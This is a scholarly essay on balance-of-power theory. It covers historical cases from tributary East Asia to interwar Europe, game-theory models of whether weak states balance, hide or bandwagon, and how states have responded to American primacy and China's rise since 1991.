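Korea, Vietnam and, less regularly, Japan acknowledged the Chinese emperor's higher rank by sending envoys with tribute. They received gifts, trade and recognition in return, and mostly governed themselves. David Kang, who wrote the 2007 book's chapter on the region, attributed the order's stability to China's strength, the profits of trade, ideas about China's identity, and a shared acceptance of rank. In *East Asia before the West* (2010), Kang counted only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841.

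Both wars help show what China's neighbours would accept. China's Ming dynasty invaded Vietnam in 1406 and annexed it. Vietnamese rebels drove the Chinese out by the end of 1427, and their leader then resumed sending tribute. Vietnam was willing to treat China as its superior but would fight to avoid being ruled by it. In 1592 the Japanese ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi invaded Korea on the way to conquering China. No neighbour joined him. Korea sought China's protection, and China sent an army to help.

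Korean kingdoms had behaved in similar ways much earlier. In the seventh century Paekche and Silla complained to China's Tang dynasty that a third kingdom, Koguryŏ, was stopping their tribute missions. Silla later joined the Tang in destroying Paekche and Koguryŏ, fought Tang troops in the 670s to keep them from ruling the peninsula, and went on sending tribute. Whether Silla appears to have bandwagoned or resisted therefore depends on whether one counts alliances or wars.

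Kang's count of two wars depends on who counts as China. The Manchus invaded Korea in 1627 and 1636, before they took Beijing, and the second invasion forced the Korean king to abandon the Ming. Some Koreans kept using the Ming calendar in private for generations. Their loyalty suggests that people can sincerely believe an order is legitimate, but the king's submission suggests that force decided which order Korea served. The count also leaves out China's long wars with steppe peoples, who captured a Ming emperor in 1449.

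A small neighbour had little chance of beating China, had little to fear if it paid tribute, and may have thought the arrangement proper. Any of these could explain why it deferred, so it is hard to tell acceptance from resignation. Vietnam's record suggests that having little to fear mattered a good deal, because its conduct changed when China tried to annex it and changed back when China stopped.

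Scholars still disagree about this history. In a review, Hui praised *The Oxford Handbook of History and International Relations* for questioning settled pictures of Western order but thought Kang's chapter on Asia had missed chances to do the same for Asian ideas and practices. *Editors' Response*, a reply to the reviews, suggests that Hui and Kang may disagree more about the history than about method. Kang's chapter calls for close study of local conflicts and rejects the simpler claims that China presided over a peaceful hierarchy or that Asian states fought and grew much as European ones did. This position is more cautious than the idea of a long Chinese peace, and Korea's record fits it well.

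### Why balancing failed

The first cause Kaufman and colleagues discuss is free riding, or buck-passing. A state far from the danger can wait for nearer states to fight, and a state on the front line may prefer a mild hegemony to destruction.

Uncertainty made this worse, because several states often wanted to dominate and opposing one could help another. The alliance of 284 BC ruined Qi and cleared the way for Qin, and the Greeks used Rome against Macedon. In Mexico after 1519, Tlaxcala fought beside the Spanish against its enemies, the Aztecs. Reform was also hard to copy in time, because it usually threatened nobles or officials who could block it.

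The inability to govern conquered territory, rather than an opposing alliance, often held empires back. Assyria's control of neighbouring Babylonia kept changing, and Babylonian forces eventually helped destroy Assyria. Qin and Rome overcame this limit with better roads, officials and record-keeping.

New states could also restore a balance. As an empire expands, it meets peoples outside the system, and some of them organise to resist it. The Medes of western Iran helped to bring down Assyria, and by the 70s BC the Parthians were a rival to Rome in the Levant. Kaufman and colleagues cite the German historian Ludwig Dehio, who thought Europe's balance had survived in the same way, through the entry of Russia and the United States. But newcomers can also conquer the states already there, as Rome did in Greece and Spain did in Mexico. Geography had no consistent effect either. The sea held back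 Persia, but Rome used it to move armies.

### Objections to the findings

A collection of famous empires could easily exaggerate how often one state wins. The dates a study covers also affect its result. Hui's Chinese case ends in 221 BC, the year of unification. A study that stopped in 300 BC would have found more than 350 years without lasting domination, while one that began after 221 BC would have found lasting domination.

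Observing a system at regular intervals avoids this problem. Wilkinson (2004), in *The Power Configuration Sequence of the Central World System, 1500-700 BC*, classified the distribution of power in the ancient Middle East every ten years, using seven categories, and found that systems with several great powers and systems with one were the most common. A companion study, *Power Polarity In The Far Eastern World System*, covers East Asia every 25 years from 1025 BC to AD 1850. It found no support for treating any one arrangement as normal, whether several great powers, a hegemon or a universal empire. These results count more against Waltz than against the weaker claim that balances are common, and they also count against the view that empire is the norm.

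Dominance may still be rarer than this record suggests. Eckstein, who wrote the 2007 book's chapter on Rome's rise, says systems with a single great power are rare. His only modern example is the United States after 1991, since Napoleon and nineteenth-century Britain always had rivals. Part of the disagreement is about where to draw a system's boundaries. Rome had no equal in the Mediterranean after 188 BC, but it had one a century later if the system includes Iran.

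The ancient evidence is also thin, and much of it comes from the winners. An alliance of about a dozen rulers fought Assyria at Qarqar in Syria in 853 BC, and the main account is an inscription by the Assyrian king. He says he won, but he had to fight the same alliance several more times in the next decade, which suggests he did not. Davenport (2016), a thesis on a later Assyrian king, includes a chapter on how historians came to believe in a series of anti-Assyrian coalitions and which ones the sources support. For China, the standard history dates from more than a century after Qin's victory. It places Su Qin, the most famous organiser of alliances against Qin, in the same period as the diplomat who tricked Chu, but silk manuscripts found in 1973 place him a generation later. Hui's counts of wars are probably more reliable than the stories about how particular alliances broke up.

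Missing records could make balancing look more or less common than it was. A chronicler is more likely to mention a great alliance than a small state that kept quiet, but secret alliance talks that failed usually left no trace.

Dominance can last even when other states try to prevent it, so Kaufman and colleagues studied attempts at resistance as well as results. They found eight alliances against Qin, the coalition at Qarqar, and Macedon's wars with Rome. Resistance was often late or divided, and sometimes aimed at the wrong state. This record is consistent with the weaker claim that some states will resist, but not with the claim that resistance will usually succeed.

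Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, a review of four recent books, similarly separated theories of why states balance, theories of how power comes to be evenly spread, and balance-of-power theory proper, which says that systems naturally tend towards balance. He judged that the books gave strong grounds for rejecting the third, and that counting milder forms of opposition as balancing would not save it. In *Realism and the Great Balance of Power Debate* (2009), a blog post from the month before, he complained that scholars spent too much effort on whether France and Germany were balancing against the United States over Iraq, when the theory's real problems lay largely "elsewhere in time and space". The Chinese record also counts against a natural tendency towards balance, but it fits theories of balancing better, because the states that Qin destroyed had spent three centuries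 stopping one another.

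## Models of when weaker states balance, hide or bandwagon

The six states that Qin conquered would have been safer in a lasting alliance, but each had reasons to stay out of one or leave it. Several theorists have tried to state such reasons precisely enough to predict what a threatened government will do. A small game with invented numbers illustrates the problem.

### A coalition that needs four of six

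Six weak states of equal size face one strong state. Resistance succeeds if at least four join it. Full independence is worth 10 points to each state, and each state that joins the resistance spends 2 points' worth of money and soldiers.

| Choice | If resistance succeeds | If resistance fails |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 8 | 0 |
| Hide | 10 | 5 |
| Side with the strong state | 3 | 6 |

A hider benefits from a successful resistance without joining it, but loses half its independence if the strong state wins. A state that bandwagons gets slightly better terms than a hider if the strong state wins, but has to live among angry neighbours if the strong state loses.

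A state's best choice depends on what the other five do. If two or fewer of them join the resistance, it fails whatever the sixth state does, so the sixth should side with the strong, which gives it 6. If exactly three join, resistance succeeds only if the sixth state joins too, and joining gives it 8. If four or more join, resistance succeeds without the sixth state, which should hide and get 10.

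Two outcomes are stable, meaning that no state gains by changing its choice alone. In one, all six side with the strong state and get 6 each. In the other, four join the alliance and get 8 each, while two hide and get 10 each. All six do better in the second outcome, but if they start on the strong state's side, four have to switch together, because one that switches alone gets nothing. An alliance of all six is not stable. Any one member could leave without breaking it, but if three leave for that reason, it fails.

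Governments usually have to guess what the others will do. The next table gives a state's average payoff for four sets of guesses.

| Chance that exactly three others join | Chance that four or more others join | Join | Hide | Side with the strong | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1.2 | 5.3 | 5.9 | Side with the strong |
| 20% | 20% | 3.2 | 6.0 | 5.4 | Hide |
| 70% | 20% | 7.2 | 6.0 | 5.4 | Join |
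| 10% | 80% | 7.2 | 9.0 | 3.6 | Hide |

A little confidence in the others therefore moves a state from bandwagoning to hiding, and more can move it to balancing, but a state that is nearly sure the others will manage goes back to hiding.

The strong state can also change the payoffs. If it raises the reward it offers from 6 to 9, even a state whose help would be decisive does better by siding with it. The strong state needs to attract only three of the six, since the remaining three cannot win.

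One remedy is for each state to promise to fight only if enough others do. In 1938, according to Savic and Shirkey's *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* (2017), an aide to the Polish foreign minister told a senior British official that Poland would fight beside Britain and France if they resisted Germany over Czechoslovakia, and would otherwise take the Czechoslovak district around Těšín. Britain and France did not resist, and Poland took the district. Conditional promises still require one state to act first. When German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936, Belgium, Poland and Czechoslovakia all declared their loyalty to France and waited for it to act, but it did not. The coalition of 1813 had less of this difficulty because Russia was already fighting.

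### What small states want most, and the case for waiting

Eric Labs's *Do Weak States Bandwagon?* (1992) ranks the options of a small state facing a great power, assuming that the state wants above all to keep its independence. It would most like others to contain the threat while it sacrifices little. Its second choice is to accept the burdens of an alliance, and its third is to fight, alone if necessary. Submission comes last because a state that submits depends on the goodwill of the power it fears.

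The German war of 1866 fits this order fairly well. Bavaria, Saxony, Hanover, Württemberg and several smaller states sided with Austria against Prussia, although Prussia was more aggressive and its troops could reach some of them within days. Hanover's army fought without Austrian or Bavarian help and surrendered, and Prussia annexed the kingdom. However, these states had a legal reason to side with Austria, since the German Confederation had voted to mobilise against Prussia.

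The top of Labs's ranking correctly predicts what nearly all of Europe's small states did in 1939, when they hoped that Britain and France would deal with Germany. The bottom predicts much less well. That autumn the three Baltic states accepted Soviet bases, while Finland refused similar demands and fought alone. A fixed ranking cannot explain why governments under similar pressure chose differently within a few months. Finland had a larger army than any of the Baltic states and far better terrain for defence, but the ranking leaves out both because it ignores the chances of success.

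Political scientist Robert Powell's *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) presents a game-theory model in which the chances of success are central. One of three states attacks another, and the third can help the victim, help the attacker or wait. Helping the stronger side makes victory more likely, but leaves the helper facing a more powerful partner when they divide the gains. A state that waits avoids the losses of fighting but must later deal with whoever wins.

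A simplified version with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. The attacker has 50 units of strength, the victim 30 and the third state 20. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the strength in the war, and winners absorb the losers' resources. When only two states remain, they divide all the resources in proportion to their original strength plus anything either has absorbed alone.

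- If the third state joins the attacker, it has a 70 per cent chance of winning and then gets two-sevenths of the total, for an average of 20 per cent.
- If it joins the victim, it has a 50 per cent chance of winning and then gets two-fifths, which also averages 20 per cent.
- If it waits, it faces a winner with 80 units and keeps 20 per cent.

The three averages are the same, so the third state should wait, because waiting avoids the losses of fighting. A government that fears destruction more than it wants a large share has a further reason to stay out of the war, or to prefer the attacker's 70 per cent to the victim's 50.

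The result changes if armies are stronger fighting together than separately. Suppose a coalition's strength is one and a half times the sum of its parts. Joining the attacker is then worth 22 per cent on average and joining the victim 24 per cent, so taking a side is worthwhile if the losses from fighting are small enough. In Powell's more complex game, the attacker considers the third state's likely response when choosing its victim, and states differ in how willing they are to bear the losses of war. Powell found no general tendency to balance. States often waited, and sometimes they joined the attacker.

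Powell did not test his theoretical argument on a dataset of alignments. Prussia's long neutrality after 1795 and Soviet policy from the autumn of 1939 both resemble the waiting he describes. France's collapse in 1940 showed how badly waiting can go if the war is short and leaves the winner stronger. The game's main limit is that the third state chooses after an attack has begun, which makes the game less useful for explaining alliances that governments form to prevent one.

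### How others' reactions change as one state grows

These games fix the strong state's strength, but real states rise and decline. *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (Fiammenghi, 2011) argued that other states' reaction to a growing power changes direction twice. It defined security as a state's probability of survival, measured power relative to other states, and described three stages.

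1. At first, more power makes a state safer. It becomes a more useful ally and a more dangerous enemy, and its rivals find the trouble of organising against it greater than the threat.
2. Past a first threshold, more power makes it less safe. Its allies begin to fear its control more than they fear their common enemies, and some leave. Neutral states see that they may soon have no choice but to submit, and join the other side.
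3. Past a second threshold, no coalition could defeat it. Resistance is pointless, the others fall into line, and more power makes it safer again.

Fiammenghi put the first threshold at about a third of the military capabilities in the system, the level at which Levy and Thompson had found great powers uniting against the leading land power. The second threshold is in principle 50 per cent, where the leader has as much capability as all the other states combined, but he lowered it to about 45 per cent because coalitions never work perfectly.

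These figures leave only a narrow range for balancing. If the other states have 600,000 soldiers between them, a leader reaches a third of the total with 300,000 and 45 per cent with about 490,000. Historians' estimates of past armies can easily be wrong by enough to put a state on the wrong side of either threshold. Both figures come from earlier research rather than from a test of the curve, and Fiammenghi called the first preliminary and said further work should adjust it.

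He supported the argument with historical comparisons. France was at its safest in 1739 and 1740, when it was not overwhelmingly strong, and was in growing danger in 1807, when it was the strongest power in Europe. Germany was more secure in 1887, at the centre of Bismarck's web of agreements, than in 1908, when it was much stronger. But poor diplomacy alone could explain Germany's loss of security, since Bismarck's successors let his treaty with Russia lapse and then started a naval race with Britain.

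Fiammenghi also objected to counting how many states balance. He wanted to measure how much other states' choices make the leading state safer or less safe. Austria's or Russia's choice could ruin Napoleon, for example, while Saxony's or Denmark's made little difference to him. On this measure balancing can "prevail" even when most states hide or submit, so the measure is little help in predicting what a weak state will do.

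He expected weaker states to bandwagon in the last stage, but they could also defer to the leader while keeping their distance, as Vietnam did with China.

A leader in the dangerous middle stage can try to reduce resistance by hiding its ambitions, appealing to a shared ideology, or paying others to accept its growth. The flaw in paying, Fiammenghi argued, is that the leader has no need to continue once it passes the second threshold. The recipients can foresee this, so they may take the money for a while and then turn on the leader before it reaches that point.

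### Promises that a strong state cannot make

Savic and Shirkey's theory is based on the same difficulty. They argue that all balancing results from commitment problems, in which a state cannot make a believable promise because it will later have a reason to break it. A rising state may sincerely intend to stop after one gain, but it could change its mind or its government, and by then it will be stronger. If the rising state could bind itself, the others would accept a deal and save the cost of arms and alliances.

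The claim is close to true by definition, since they define balancing as arming or allying against a threat that has not yet materialised. A state that could rely on the other state's promises would see no such threat. The claim is still useful because it helps us look for what can make a promise believable. Britain long opposed French control of what is now Belgium, which was a good base for an invasion, but in 1713 it insisted that Austria take the territory. Austria had almost no navy, so Britain did not have to trust its intentions.

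Their first model has one challenger and one state that may balance. The challenger is considering a move, such as seizing land. The move has a value in itself and also shifts the balance of power in the challenger's favour. Balancing cancels this shift. The other state balances if it would lose at least as much from the shift as it would give up to balance. In the invented example below, the shift is worth 5, the other state gives up 4 to balance and the challenger gives up 3 to make the move.

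| Challenger's main aim | Value of the land itself | Challenger's payoff if nobody balances | Challenger's payoff if the other state balances | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power over its rival | 1 | 3 | −2 | It expects balancing and stays at home. |
| The land | 4 | 6 | 1 | It takes the land, and the other state balances. |

The threat of balancing stops the more aggressive challenger, whose gain depends on the shift in power, but not one that mainly wants the land. A state that presses on despite a hostile alliance may therefore be less dangerous than it looks. An aggressive state does better with a series of small moves, each too minor to be worth resisting.

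This result depends on balancing working perfectly. If the coalition might fail, an aggressive state has a reason to gamble, as Germany did in 1939. The model also leaves out war. Savic and Shirkey think their result would still hold if war were possible, because an aggressive state does not want to fight before it is ready, but they do not show this formally.

In a version of the model where the second state sees only an imperfect signal of the challenger's intentions, it balances at a lower level of apparent danger, and sometimes balances against a threat it would have done better to ignore.

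### Unknown strength and the temptation to delay

Their second model has several potential balancers and several rounds in which to act. A coalition is just large enough when

(*n* / *N*) × *x* = *α* × (*β* + *γ*).

Here *n* is the number of states that balance, *N* is the number that could, and *x* is what each contributes. For the challenger, *α* is its aggressiveness, from 0 to 1, *β* is its current share of power, and *γ* is how much its latest move would add to that share.

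Suppose ten states could each contribute 1 to balancing a fully aggressive challenger, which has a 0.4 share of power and is about to gain another 0.1. Five states are enough to balance it. If the ten know these figures but are unsure of the challenger's intentions, five of them can form a coalition and wait to see whether they need it. If they are sure it is aggressive but its present share could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, they may need as few as four states or as many as seven. Nobody then knows whether a fifth member would complete the coalition or whether two more would still be needed. Savic and Shirkey conclude that uncertainty about strength does more to prevent balancing than uncertainty about intentions.

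They test this on Britain and France between 1936 and 1938. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, had called Hitler's government "very dangerous" as early as 1933, and most ministers agreed. Estimates of German strength were much less accurate. Before March 1936 the Rhineland held about 22,000 regular infantry, whom Germany described as police, and some 200,000 men in party formations and labour battalions. The French army staff put the total at 295,000 and classed them all as fully trained soldiers. General Maurice Gamelin, who headed the staff, also left the Polish and Czechoslovak divisions out of his comparison with German forces. In 1938 Britain and France each tended to measure its own forces against Germany's instead of adding British and French forces together.

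France did have serious weaknesses. In 1935 its army had no anti-tank weapons, and only 195,000 of its 651,000 soldiers were properly trained. But a government that does not want to fight has a motive to believe gloomy estimates, and Savic and Shirkey allow that leaders may have been looking for reasons to do nothing. If so, the gloomy estimates were partly a result of the decision to do nothing, and the case is weaker evidence that uncertainty caused that decision.

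They also conclude that states are more tempted to delay balancing than to leave it to others, which is called buck-passing. Both governments expected to be better armed in a year or two. Neville Chamberlain, as chancellor and later as prime minister, thought that rearming too fast would wreck the economy Britain would need in a long war. Yet the evidence does not rule out buck-passing. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary in 1936, wanted to buy time and hoped that Germany would turn east, which would have left the fighting to Poland, Czechoslovakia or the Soviet Union.

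The model gives this conclusion little support. In its payoffs, a state suffers the same loss from the challenger whether or not it joins the coalition, so the loss doesn't affect its choice. It gains by joining if the benefits of its own defence effort outweigh the burden, whatever the others do and however dangerous the challenger is. The payoffs therefore remove most of the temptation to free-ride by assumption. Savic and Shirkey discuss the benefits of delay only in words, because the formal version assumes that acting sooner is better. The model also makes each state choose between balancing and doing nothing, whereas Britain and France rearmed and appeased at the same time.

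### Hiding or joining in eastern Europe

Savic and Shirkey compare hiding with bandwagoning for states that have ruled out balancing. They infer this part of their theory from the models rather than building a new one. Bandwagoning becomes more attractive as the coalition against the challenger looks weaker, as the challenger's plans look more likely to upset existing borders, and as its offers look larger and more believable. Bandwagoning is also more likely if the weak state depends on trade with the challenger, or if the challenger lies between the state and its possible allies. Mountains, distance and working international organisations favour hiding or resistance.

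The largest rewards should come from a challenger that is strong enough to win but still wants help, because a weak challenger cannot deliver land and an overwhelming one does not need to share it.

Poland, Yugoslavia, Romania and Hungary all had a fairly accurate idea of Hitler's intentions in the 1930s, but their opinion of Britain and France changed. Romania and Yugoslavia belonged to French-backed alliances but moved towards neutrality after the Munich agreement of September 1938, which destroyed Czechoslovakia's defences. Hungary, which wanted land from its neighbours, was cautious until Munich, then moved to Germany's side. Even so, it refused to let German troops use its railways against Poland in 1939, and let 70,000 to 100,000 Poles escape across its territory.

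Trade had the same effect. Germany paid more than the market price for Hungarian, Romanian and Yugoslav farm products, but it paid into accounts that could be used only to buy German goods. The three countries came to rely on Germany for machinery and weapons as well as for customers, so breaking with it would have been very expensive.

The four cases fit the theory, but they cannot show which part of it is right. Munich weakened the opposing coalition, broke up the regional alliances and increased Germany's economic hold at the same time, so the main causes all favoured the same response. Domestic politics also mattered. A coup reversed Yugoslavia's policy in two days, and Romania joined Germany only after its king had lost power. Poland returned to balancing in 1939 when it became Hitler's next target, at a time when its prospects of effective help were poor. A larger sample would help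 to separate these influences, but Carter noted in 2022 that researchers had yet to test many of the proposed reasons why weak states bandwagon.

### States that join wars already under way

Savic and Shirkey do have a larger sample for one decision, joining a war that has already begun. They examined all 102 cases in a standard dataset of wars between 1816 and 2007. In 15 of these, an attack forced the state to join. They sorted the other 87 by motive.

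| Motive | Cases | Won | Lost | Drew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 36 | 32 | 1 | 3 |
| Bandwagoning for territory | 25 | 12 | 13 | 0 |
| Bandwagoning for other rewards, such as aid or a great power's goodwill | 26 | 10 | 5 | 11 |

Bandwagoning is more common than balancing, by 51 cases to 36, but that lead depends on how the Korean War is coded. The United States and Britain are counted as balancing there, while eleven of their partners, including Australia, Canada and Turkey, are counted as bandwagoning with the United States. Counting those eleven as balancing too would change the totals to 47 for balancing and 40 for bandwagoning.

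Nine of the 36 balancing cases come from the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. Iraq was a danger to its neighbours, but the coalition was far stronger, so these nine cases provide little evidence about weaker states resisting a stronger one. They also help explain why balancers nearly always won.

States that joined for territory could wait to see who was winning, yet they chose the losing side slightly more than half the time. Italy, Hungary, Romania and Finland all entered the Second World War on Germany's side in 1940 or 1941, when Germany seemed to be winning. Walt expected states to join the winner once the outcome of a war looked certain, but these governments judged it certain too early. The sample includes only states that entered a war, so it doesn't show how often others hid.

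### Unequal partners

Threatened states may also fear each other. Byun (2021), in *Regional security cooperation against hegemonic threats*, argues that neighbours facing the same potential hegemon cooperate less when one of them is much stronger than the other. A military alliance lets both partners build up their forces, but the one with more people and industry can add more. If an alliance leads to ten new divisions and eight belong to the larger partner, the smaller one is safer from the hegemon but more exposed to its ally. Byun expects the smaller partner to delay and obstruct cooperation, even while it agrees about the common danger.

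Byun tests this on French policy towards West Germany from 1945 to 1965. Both countries feared the Soviet Union. In September 1950 the United States proposed to rearm West Germany, which had no army but had greater industrial potential than France. The French government responded with the Pleven Plan, under which German soldiers would serve in small units inside a European army, with no general staff of their own. France signed a treaty based on the plan in 1952, but the French parliament rejected it in August 1954. At the end of that year, 23 per cent of the French army was still committed in Indochina, which made a new German army look more formidable.

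French policy changed as France's position improved. France tested an atomic bomb in 1960, and the end of the Algerian war in 1962 freed much of its army. President Charles de Gaulle then sought close defence ties with West Germany and signed a treaty of cooperation in January 1963. The Soviet threat does not explain the change well, because French officials were pessimistic about Soviet intentions throughout, apart from a brief spell of optimism in 1956. West Germany was now the reluctant partner, and its parliament added a preamble to the treaty stressing the tie to the United States. The results disappointed de Gaulle.

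Other explanations fit much of this history. France had suffered three German invasions in seventy years, and many of its politicians would probably have distrusted a German army of any size. The historians Michael Creswell and Marc Trachtenberg argue that French leaders accepted German rearmament in principle earlier than their public resistance suggests, and were partly managing opinion at home. American troops in Europe also made delay less dangerous. If France had faced the Soviet army without them, it might have cooperated despite the same fears.

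Outside guarantees eventually ended the deadlock. In the autumn of 1954 Britain promised to keep four divisions and an air force on the continent, and West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons. France then let it join NATO in 1955. The dispute between France and West Germany was a commitment problem, and Britain, as a third party, helped solve it by making West Germany's promises less risky to accept.

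### Conditions and the strategies they favour

Several of these conditions usually apply at once, and they can favour different strategies. In the summer of 1940, for example, Sweden's isolation favoured bandwagoning, but Germany could get Swedish ore by trade, which favoured hiding. None of the models has a tested rule for weighing one condition against another.

| Condition | Strategy it favours | Reason |
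|---|---|---|
| Few other states look likely to resist. | Bandwagoning, or hiding if the strong state tolerates neutrals | A lone resister pays the cost and loses. |
| One more member would make the coalition strong enough. | Balancing | The state's own choice decides the result. |
| Enough others are already resisting. | Hiding or buck-passing | The state benefits without paying. |
| Two other states are at war and neither is likely to win quickly. | Waiting | The state saves the cost of fighting, and the winner may be exhausted. |
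| The leading land power has between about a third and 45 per cent of military strength. | Balancing by great powers | The danger is serious and a coalition can still win. |
| The leader has more than about 45 per cent. | Bandwagoning or hiding | No likely coalition can win. |
| The rising state cannot make a believable promise to stop, and resistance is affordable. | Balancing | Acting now costs less than facing a stronger opponent later. |
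| Nobody knows how large a coalition is necessary. | Delay or hiding | Joining may be wasted effort. |
| A likely winner offers land and needs help. | Bandwagoning | The reward is large and believable. |
| The state is remote or hard to invade, and has nothing the strong state badly wants. | Hiding | Conquest would cost more than it is worth. |
| The state depends on the strong state's trade. | Bandwagoning or hiding | Resistance would damage its economy at once. |
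| One threatened neighbour is much stronger than another. | Seeking shelter with an outside power | The weaker neighbour fears its partner as well as the common enemy. |

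## Responses to dominant powers from 1991 to 2026

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the United States became the only great power. Waltz and other realists predicted in print that states would balance against it. The years since are unusually good evidence because the realists made their prediction before anyone knew the result.

### The missing coalition

The political scientist Christopher Layne predicted in 1993 that new great powers would end American dominance between 2000 and 2010. Waltz also expected American dominance to be brief, and thought NATO would dwindle and finally disappear without an enemy. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he listed the powers most likely to restore a balance: China, Japan, the European Union or a coalition under Germany, and, in the more distant future, Russia.

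No such coalition formed against the United States. T. V. Paul, in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005), put the American share of world military spending in 2004–05 at more than 47 per cent. Yet China, France, Germany, India and Russia had neither raised their defence budgets significantly nor allied against the United States. NATO grew from 16 members in 1991 to 32 in 2024. Layne conceded in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006) that his and Waltz's predictions "were wrong", though he still defended the reasoning behind them.

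The United States may have been too strong to oppose. The political scientist William Wohlforth argued that beyond a certain concentration of power, balancing becomes too demanding to attempt. The American share of spending, 47 per cent, is slightly above the level at which Fiammenghi expected resistance to become pointless, and many of the other large spenders were American allies. Layne added that it is harder to bring down an established hegemon than to stop a rising one. Paul disagreed, arguing that nuclear powers can deter each other without equal forces, so China and Russia together might have been strong enough to balance the United States. But nuclear weapons also protect China and Russia from conquest, which gives them less reason to form an alliance.

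Paul's explanation was that the second-rank powers did not fear for their independence. This fits Walt's theory, as well as Levy and Thompson's finding that leading sea powers meet little resistance. Lieber and Alexander (2005), in *Waiting for Balancing*, similarly argued that American policy threatened only a few governments and terrorist groups. Of the governments it did threaten, Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its ruler. North Korea armed itself, testing a nuclear bomb in 2006, and the same family still rules it.

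Waltz answered that balancing takes time. The Cold War had left only one great power, whereas earlier great wars had left several. His theory predicted that a balance would return but not when, though he thought that in historical perspective it would come "in the blink of an eye". Without a date, that forecast cannot be proved wrong, but his list of candidates can be checked. He was right about China, which by 2024 accounted for about 12 per cent of world military spending, against 37 per cent for the United States. He expected Japan to acquire nuclear weapons, but it tightened its alliance with Washington instead. The European Union, another of his candidates, still has no army.

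China's build-up is internal balancing and the best evidence for Waltz in this period, but it is much weaker evidence that states unite against a dominant power. China's only mutual defence treaty is with North Korea. Russia signed one with North Korea in 2024, and North Korean troops then fought Ukraine on Russia's side. But when the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Russia and China condemned the attack and sent no forces.

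### Soft balancing

In the 2000s several scholars argued that states were resisting the United States by quieter means. Paul used "soft balancing" for limited diplomatic coalitions, especially at the United Nations. Their members hint that they could go further if the strong state does. In his first case, Kosovo in 1999, Russia and China would not let the Security Council authorise the bombing of Yugoslavia. In his second, Iraq in 2002–03, France, Germany and Russia opposed the invasion. The United States and its partners went ahead both times. In *Soft Balancing against the United States* (2005), Pape thought such measures could still delay and frustrate American policy. He warned that they could lead to hard balancing, with arms and alliances, if the United States kept up aggressive unilateral policies.

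The main objection is that the term relabels ordinary disagreement. Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, argued that an act counts as balancing only if the state would not have taken it had the United States been less powerful. They proposed four other motives: economic interest, regional security, a dispute over the policy itself, and domestic politics. They then looked at the four cases that supporters cited most:

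- Russia's help for Iran's nuclear programme
- Russia's partnerships with China and India
- military cooperation within the European Union
- opposition to the Iraq war.

They found no evidence in any of them that fear of American power had influenced the other major powers. Germany's chancellor, for example, had campaigned against an Iraq war in a close election in 2002. American allies had also been uncooperative in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union still balanced the United States. France left NATO's military command and bought up American gold, and the main European allies would not help in Vietnam.

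This test is probably too strict, because a government can dislike both a policy and the power behind it. Waltz quotes the French foreign minister Hubert Védrine wishing for a world "of several poles, not just a single one", a complaint about American power in general. But the opposition over Iraq did not develop into harder forms of balancing. France, the most prominent opponent, rejoined NATO's military command in 2009. Pape could reply that the United States had not launched another invasion on that scale, so the condition for his forecast was never met. Either way, a few votes and speeches that failed to stop a war are poor evidence that weaker states unite against the strong.

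### Hedging in Southeast Asia

China's rise left its smaller neighbours dealing with two strong powers, China and the United States. Most have avoided choosing between them. Kuik (2026), in *Actively Choosing Not to Choose*, explains this by arguing that a small power should take sides only if it faces an unambiguous threat and has an ally it can rely on. If it takes sides without both, it risks being dragged into a war or abandoned in one, and it loses the benefits of having two rivals court it.

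Kuik does not regard this as passivity. Southeast Asian governments used their association, ASEAN, to set up regional forums and bring China, the United States and Russia into them. This resembles a combination of hedging and what Schroeder calls transcending. The region has not always responded this way. Kuik notes that ASEAN's five founders all leaned towards the West during the Cold War, and Parameswaran (2026) cites Thailand's alliance with imperial Japan in the Second World War.

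The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Anatomy of Choice Alignment Index (AOCAI) Description* (2025) describes a measure of countries' alignment with the United States and China. The index averages twenty indicators, including trade, military exercises and diplomatic signals. For most of them, the score is the American percentage of the combined American and Chinese value. A country that imports $3 billion of goods from the United States and $9 billion from China scores 25 on imports. An average of 45 to 55 counts as hedging.

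| Country | Average score, 1995–2024 | Position on the index |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 60 | Aligned with the United States |
| Indonesia | 49 | Hedging |
| Singapore | 48 | Hedging |
| Malaysia | 47 | Hedging |
| Thailand | 45 | Hedging |
| Brunei | 44 | Aligned with China |
| Vietnam | 43 | Aligned with China |
| Cambodia | 38 | Aligned with China |
| Laos | 29 | Heavily aligned with China |
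| Myanmar | 24 | Heavily aligned with China |

Indonesia's score fell from 56 in 1995–2009 to 43 in 2010–2024. Khong Yuen Fong, one of the project's two leaders, told the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2025) that the region was moving away from the United States and towards China. He attributed this to rulers' wish to stay in power, economic opportunity, doubts about America's commitment, and geography. He also described Brunei and Vietnam as hedgers, although their thirty-year averages fall just outside the hedging range. Thailand and Brunei differ by only one point, which is too little to justify different labels.

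Part of the drift may not reflect decisions about alignment. If a country's imports from the United States stay at $3 billion while its imports from China rise from $3 billion to $9 billion, its import score falls from 50 to 25, even if its foreign policy has not changed. China is also the largest trading partner of Japan and Australia, both American allies. The index's designers acknowledge that it treats every gain for one power as a loss for the other and leaves out ties with American allies in the region, so it may understate American influence.

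Surveys give a more balanced picture. The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks people who follow regional affairs which power ASEAN should choose if it had to. The share choosing China was 50.5 per cent in 2024 (Malay Mail, 2026), 47.7 per cent in 2025 and 52 per cent in 2026 (The Star, *Asean survey finds China overtaking US as strategic partner*, 2026). The 2026 survey covered 2,008 people in eleven countries. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about two points, so the result is close to an even split. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Pushing Southeast Asia Toward China* (2026) notes that more than half of the respondents named American leadership as their biggest geopolitical concern. But Fulcrum's *A Harder Balance to Keep in Southeast Asia* reports that people worried about China's growing influence still outnumber those who welcome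 it.

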